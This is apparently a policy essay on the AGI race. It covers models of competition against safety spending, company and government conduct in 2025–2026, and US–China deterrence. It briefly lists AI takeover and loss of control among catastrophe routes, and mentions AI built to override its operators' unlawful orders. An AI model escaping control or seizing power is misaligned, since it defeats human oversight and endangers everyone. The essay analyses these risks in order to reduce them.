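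Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This is Tan's argument, but here it applies only when the market is crowded.

In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded race it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with only a few companies it can make AGI safer, because they spend enough of the extra on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few competitors. A regulator would need to know whether the number of companies was above or below the critical number, and that depends on how likely companies think doom is. A government can also merge only the companies in its own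 country, so if the United States combined all its laboratories into one, it would still face competition from China.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to safer, slower development, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they would slow only part of the way, and that a rule binding everyone would achieve much more.

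In Gan's example, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would only reduce the risk to about 54%.

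The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a forecast. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model therefore shows how much of the racing would have to come from competition if the scenario were right, but it cannot show that competition makes real companies race.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not mention speed. Audits could make each AI model safer but would do little about the pressure from behind, because a company would still gain just as much by getting ahead.

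### How large a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner argues that if a close rival makes a leader neglect safety, a healthy lead should let it take more care, because it can give up part of that lead to get safety right. He puts more hope in this than in a treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling an international agreement on safety "fanciful".

The Armstrong model supports the first half of this argument and helps to put a number on it. Capability and safety trade off one for one in the model, so a lead of 1 is the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose, then, that full precautions take two years. The leader's safety level would be as follows:

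| Leader's head start | Follower's enmity is 1 | Follower's enmity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 10% |
| 3 months | 13% | 31% |
| 7 months | 29% | 73% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

If China thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, the present American lead of about seven months leaves time for less than a third of the necessary precautions. A lead of two years, Aschenbrenner's figure, would be just enough. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that stopping chip smuggling and distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow time for between half and all of the precautions.

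But a longer lead need not make the leader safer, because the measures that lengthen it can also raise enmity. Tighter export controls, for example, might lengthen the lead from seven months to 12 but also convince Beijing that Washington means to keep it down for good. If that raised Beijing's enmity from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 73% to 50%. Nobody can measure enmity well enough to say whether this would happen.

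A company also has to consider its lead over its nearest rival, which is usually American. If that lead is three months, the company has only three months for extra safety work before it loses its lead, even if China is seven months behind. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works only if the government can stop American companies from racing one another.

### Whether a leader would spend it

In the Armstrong model, a leader always spends as much of its lead on safety as it usefully can, because winning easily is worth no more than winning narrowly. But a real company can use a lead to win customers and investors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this benefit in its model, where each of two firms earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises steadily. Once the more capable AI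 exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, there is a stable pattern in which the follower races to catch up while the leader goes some way beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are not too far above the safe level, but they may race if they are well above it. At middling levels of risk, racing and pausing are both stable, so what each firm expects of the other can determine which happens.

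In this model, safety research advances at a fixed rate no matter how much the firms spend on it, so a leader cannot speed it up and can only wait. The model also assumes that the firms can see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh instead let each firm hide new capabilities for a while, as leading American laboratories already do, restraint becomes harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

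A leader will use its lead to slow down only if it believes the risk is high. Trump's confidence in the American lead has not made him willing to slow down. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. Until then, the fear of coming second had justified those risks.

Amodei is the best example of a leader who claims to have sacrificed commercial advantage. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks it gives the company more influence over how others behave.

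Amodei's proposals for the industry differ in that they are meant to require little sacrifice from the leaders. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. If everyone slows down together, the company in front stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. That doesn't make him insincere. Bueno de Mesquita notes that companies can want common rules out of self-interest, since such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a leading company's support for slowing everyone down is not evidence that it would slow down alone.

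### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of a follower speeding up a leader came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that his company would bring some releases forward, though he did not say it would test them less.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the process blamed competition, mainly from American companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations could be true, and the shorter testing time alone doesn't show how much each contributed. That would require knowing which tests OpenAI dropped and whether they would have found anything.

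Written policies are better evidence of motive because they mention rivals directly. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made a similar move in February 2026. TIME reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, Anthropic promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought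 the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Companies have also delayed models despite the pressure. In July 2025, while Chinese companies were releasing strong open models, OpenAI postponed its first open model in years to run more safety tests. It released the model in August. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. In November 2026, when it was ahead, it also put off training its next model, partly for security.

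Anthropic's conduct fits the idea that a lead makes it easier for a company to be careful. It loosened its promise when it feared rivals would overtake it, and it slowed down when it was ahead. But by November the danger had also grown and the company was under much closer public scrutiny, so the lead, the danger or the scrutiny could explain the delay. A fair test would compare similar models that a company released with a rival close behind and with a rival far behind, but companies do not publish enough about their testing to allow this.

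### Rules and the argument from China

Governments can also give up precautions because a rival is chasing them. Rendall and colleagues fear that the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race will weaken both safety practices and the rules that govern them. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directed officials to challenge state AI laws and described the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

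It is hard to tell how much competition with China influenced these decisions. The administration favoured deregulation in many industries where no Chinese rival was close, and AI companies were lobbying for lighter rules anyway. Warnings about China also did not always prevent regulation. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, even though the state's politicians had heard the same warnings and most of the companies it covers are based there.

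## Where a strategy of racing to win breaks down

Advocates of racing can answer each of its dangers separately: better security protects against theft, nuclear weapons discourage attack, and a long lead leaves time for safety. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that these answers interfere with one another. It accepts the advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this, then considers what a rival with the same beliefs would do.

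### Theft or attack

If spies can get into the leader's project, the follower keeps pace, and the leader's work speeds up its rival. If they can't, the follower sees that it is about to lose permanently and has reason to attack before the project succeeds.

Theft can be partial, and a leader whose secrets leak slowly might stay far enough ahead to benefit, but not so far that its rival panics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with ordinary security the follower has a 50% chance of stealing enough to keep up, and a 10% chance of attacking if the theft fails. The leader then has a 45% chance of keeping its lead without being attacked. Much better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, but a follower with no other way to catch up now attacks 40% of the time when theft fails. The leader's chance of keeping its lead without being attacked rises only to 48%, while the chance of an attack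 rises from 5% to 32%.

If a failed theft led to an attack only 10% of the time, better security would be well worth having, because the leader's chance of an undisturbed lead would rise to 72% and the chance of an attack would be only 8%. The dilemma therefore depends on how likely a follower is to attack after a failed theft, and researchers disagree about that. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the top of the range of opinion on how likely a preventive war over AI is, and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the bottom.

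### When a race might not lead to war

Katzke and Futerman think a leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations, each of which weakens the case for racing.

Rivals might not attack the leader because they haven't yet understood what superintelligence would mean. But then they would have no motive to race either, so the leader could take its time. Defenders of racing have a good reply: a country's companies can race before its government understands the stakes. Z.AI and other Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not expect the winner to dominate permanently. If the United States took its time, it could lose the race to China even though the Chinese government never felt threatened enough to attack.

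That is an argument for racing quietly, which is hard to combine with a new Manhattan Project or with presidents who announce that the winner takes everything. It also holds only for a limited time, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, states become more willing to race as they grow more confident that superintelligence is possible, and each American success makes Beijing more confident.

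The leader could also try to hide its project, but Katzke and Futerman expect electricity use, construction, chip orders and the movements of researchers to reveal it. These clues show a project's size better than its progress, so a leader might build openly and conceal only how close it was. But a rival that can't judge the project's progress may attack early for fear of being too late. Katzke and Futerman rely on the same clues when they argue that inspectors could enforce a treaty. If a country could hide such a project, an attack would be less likely, but a treaty would also be harder to enforce.

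Finally, the follower might refrain from attacking because it expects to win. That requires a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into speed. The lead that was supposed to give the leader time for safety would no longer exist.

Karl Mueller suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built. They would then have good reason to spy but little reason to attack. This would make racing much safer, but only because the follower did not see the contest as winner-take-all. If the follower is right, the leader has less to gain from winning. But a follower that is wrong may realise its mistake while it can still attack.

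### Who would control the winning AI

Advocates of racing usually want the United States to win because it is a democracy. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that they tend to assume, without argument, that American values are superior. Katzke and Futerman prefer a world led by a democratic United States to one led by China or Russia, but they doubt whether a United States with superintelligence would remain democratic. A company's executives, the head of a government project or part of the security services might control the system. They would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

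American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 without becoming dictators, but superintelligence could give them a kind of power that nuclear weapons don't. A president can't use a nuclear weapon to arrest opponents or run a government department. A would-be dictator needs thousands of people to do those things, and many of them can refuse. Superintelligence could do their work. Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army, but an American ruler with one would have just as little need for anyone's consent.

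Developers could try to build an AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. Katzke and Futerman point out that its principles would have to override its operators' instructions. Somebody must choose those principles, and outsiders must be able to check that the AI follows them. Doing both takes time and public debate, and a secret crash programme allows little of either.

Weak checks at home would also make it harder to reassure China. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They acknowledge that it is hard to make this commitment credible, and add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office, or when current ones want more once dominance is within reach. Chinese leaders therefore have a selfish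 reason to care about the health of American courts and elections, which could still restrain a president after foreign governments had lost the power to do so.

### Remedies that undo each other

Most of the obvious ways to make a race safer improve one thing at the expense of another.

| Measure | What it improves | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep progress secret | Rivals find less to copy | Rivals imagine the worst, and the public cannot object |
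| Move the work to one guarded site | Spies have fewer ways in | An attacker has a single target, and a few people control the result |
| Spread the work over many sites | An attack does less damage | Spies have more ways in |
| Develop AI faster | The gap in capability widens | Researchers have less time to make each system safe |
| Publish progress | Rivals have less fear of a secret breakthrough | Rivals learn useful methods and can see when they are about to lose |

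In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts MAIM because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets. That is a good reason not to expect an attack on the American industry as it is now. But if Washington gathered the best chips and models in one guarded complex, an attacker might need only a few missiles. Katzke and Futerman add that cutting the site off from outside networks and watching the staff closely could deter the most talented researchers. If the site admitted only a few dozen people, the limit that some of RAND's experts favoured, nobody outside that group could notice if one of them misused the system.

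Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a state that develops AI twice as fast because it is racing. Its researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability before something stronger replaces it, so they can expect to learn less about how to make it safe. Advocates of racing answer that safety research needs advanced models, both as objects of study and as research assistants. That is partly true, and a state that raced by buying more chips could use some of them for safety. But much of today's safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that has decided not to stop can do little with the results.

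Making AI do what its developers intend would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- An AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A person or group misuses an obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival's project.
- A series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI because competition rewards those who do.

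Only the first problem is mainly technical. The others also need laws, treaties and public institutions, and legislatures can't work ten times as fast just because laboratories do.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about timing suggests that the leader faces risks at any speed. If AI improves gradually, the follower can see defeat coming and has time to steal or attack. If AI improves suddenly, the leader may escape interference, but control methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor. There might be a pace too fast for Beijing to react to yet slow enough for researchers to keep up with, but nobody knows what it is, and a leader in a race may not be free to choose it.

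### Four requirements at once

To succeed, a racing state must stay ahead, avoid a devastating attack, keep control of its AI, and keep the people who command the AI under the law. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each requirement, and the four are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is about 41% (0.8⁴). To have an 80% chance of meeting all four, it would need a chance of nearly 95% on each.

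These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the four chances. The failures are also probably not independent. The chance of complete success would be 80% if they always happened together, but only 20% if they never did. Some probably would happen together, since a government careless about security may be careless about safety too. For others, a lower chance of one means a higher chance of another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could make deliberate misuse more likely, presumably because someone planning a coup would want an obedient AI.

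Measures that improve one of these chances can lower the others. Suppose more secrecy and haste raised the chance of staying ahead from 80% to 90%, but lowered each of the other three chances from 80% to 75%. The state would be more likely to come first, but its chance of complete success would fall from 41% to 38%.

A 41% chance would not by itself make racing a mistake, because holding back can fail too. But a United States that came second might still be free and secure if nuclear deterrence held, whereas a loss of control could kill everyone.

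### Would nuclear weapons prevent an attack?

China would take an enormous risk by attacking the United States. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, and cite Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on this point. Patell and Guest add that Chinese leaders may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten China's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the previous ones were, they would see only a 12.5% chance that all three were true. A little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

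A surprise missile strike on American data centres therefore seems unlikely, at least for now. But defenders of racing have to explain why nuclear weapons would protect American laboratories today but fail to protect China later. If the weapons will still protect China, as Fearon argues, finishing first is not decisive and there is much less reason to race. If American superintelligence will overcome them, China's nuclear threats are most useful to it just before the Americans finish. This second position is consistent, but it means the United States would have to rely on deterrence just when China has most reason to take risks.

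Governments have risked nuclear war over smaller threats. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. He accepted that risk even though the missiles would not have let the Soviet Union dictate to the United States.

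A race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Rendall and colleagues fear that racing would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, especially states that are falling behind. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after long work on strategy and diplomacy, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

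### Would restraint help a less careful rival?

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, arguing that a one-sided pause would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues recount that the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, to reach superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

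Racing against a careless rival is sometimes safer than holding back. Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of coming first if it races and 25% if it holds back. The leader's AI has a 15% chance of escaping control if the leader races and 5% if it doesn't, while the rival's AI has a 30% chance either way. The total risk is then about 19% if the leader races and 24% if it holds back. But if racing makes both sides hurry, raising the risk to 20% for the leader's AI and 45% for the rival's, the total is about 26%, and holding back is safer.

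A leader could also hold back and share its safety research with its rival. If that cut the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, the total risk would be about 16%, the lowest of all. Rendall and colleagues recommend such sharing. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misfired Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. The comparison has limits, because a method that makes an AI more reliable also makes it more useful to an army. In this example, the leader would also still come second three times out of four, which a government that fears Chinese dominance may find unacceptable however low the risk of losing control.

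Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state has yet committed to racing. They point out that talented researchers still move between countries, that anyone can download many leading models, and that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced systems. They would expect none of this in a real race between states. Both governments have tightened their policies since they wrote in 2025, but restraint may still influence a rival that has not committed to racing.

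### Would going faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps defends a faster and more open race in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other through repeated crises. She argues that AGI, once built, could help prevent war. Before ordering a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and how the conflict might spread. Governments would keep their own systems but agree on how to test them and on some of the assumptions behind their forecasts.

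Kreps's argument assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If each year of uncertainty carried a 1% risk of a major war, the total risk would be about 18% over a 20-year wait and about 10% over a ten-year wait. That gain disappears if going faster doubles the yearly risk. It is also small if AGI is already close, and many people in the industry now expect AGI much sooner than Kreps assumed. With three years left, halving the wait would lower the risk from about 3% to 1.5%, and hurried safety work could easily raise the risk by more than that.

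Kreps also assumes that rivals can see each other's test results and how much computing power they use. She admits that a government hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer to hide both, and the leading American companies already keep some of their best models private for months. Brundage draws the opposite conclusion about speed, because he thinks competition makes developers cut corners. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would also make openness less likely. If so, the speed Kreps wants would undermine the openness that was supposed to make it safe. Her argument supports faster development much more than racing to win, because she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and rejects the idea of it as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first.

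### What the case for racing requires

Racing to superintelligence is the better bet for someone who thinks all of the following are likely:

- Superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, and a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a global catastrophe.
- The rival would build it soon even if the leader held back, and no agreement could reliably stop both.
- The leader can protect its lead without provoking a war.
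- The leader can keep control of its AI at racing speed, or will slow down in time if it can't.
- The people who control the winning AI will remain answerable to courts and voters, or their rule would still be much better than the rival's.

None of the assumptions behind racing to win is absurd, but some are hard to believe together. The more decisive the advantage from winning, the harder it is to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would let the leader win. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders will realise what is at stake much later than American ones, which means the United States would depend on China's ignorance for its safety. A sudden leap in capability would make it easier to keep China unaware until too late, but it would also make the AI harder to control.

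Someone who doubts that winning the race to AGI would be decisive can still want the United States to compete hard in chips, AI products and military technology. The resilience strategy Frelinger and Mueller propose doesn't depend on winning, so people on either side of that question can adopt it.

The claim that a rival would race regardless is the easiest to test. The United States could propose a short slowdown in training the most advanced models, and continue it only if China matched it. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese laboratories depend on learning from new American models, a few months of slower work would shrink the American lead only slightly. China's acceptance would count against the claim. A refusal would be some evidence for it, but weaker, since China might refuse simply because it was behind and suspected a trick.
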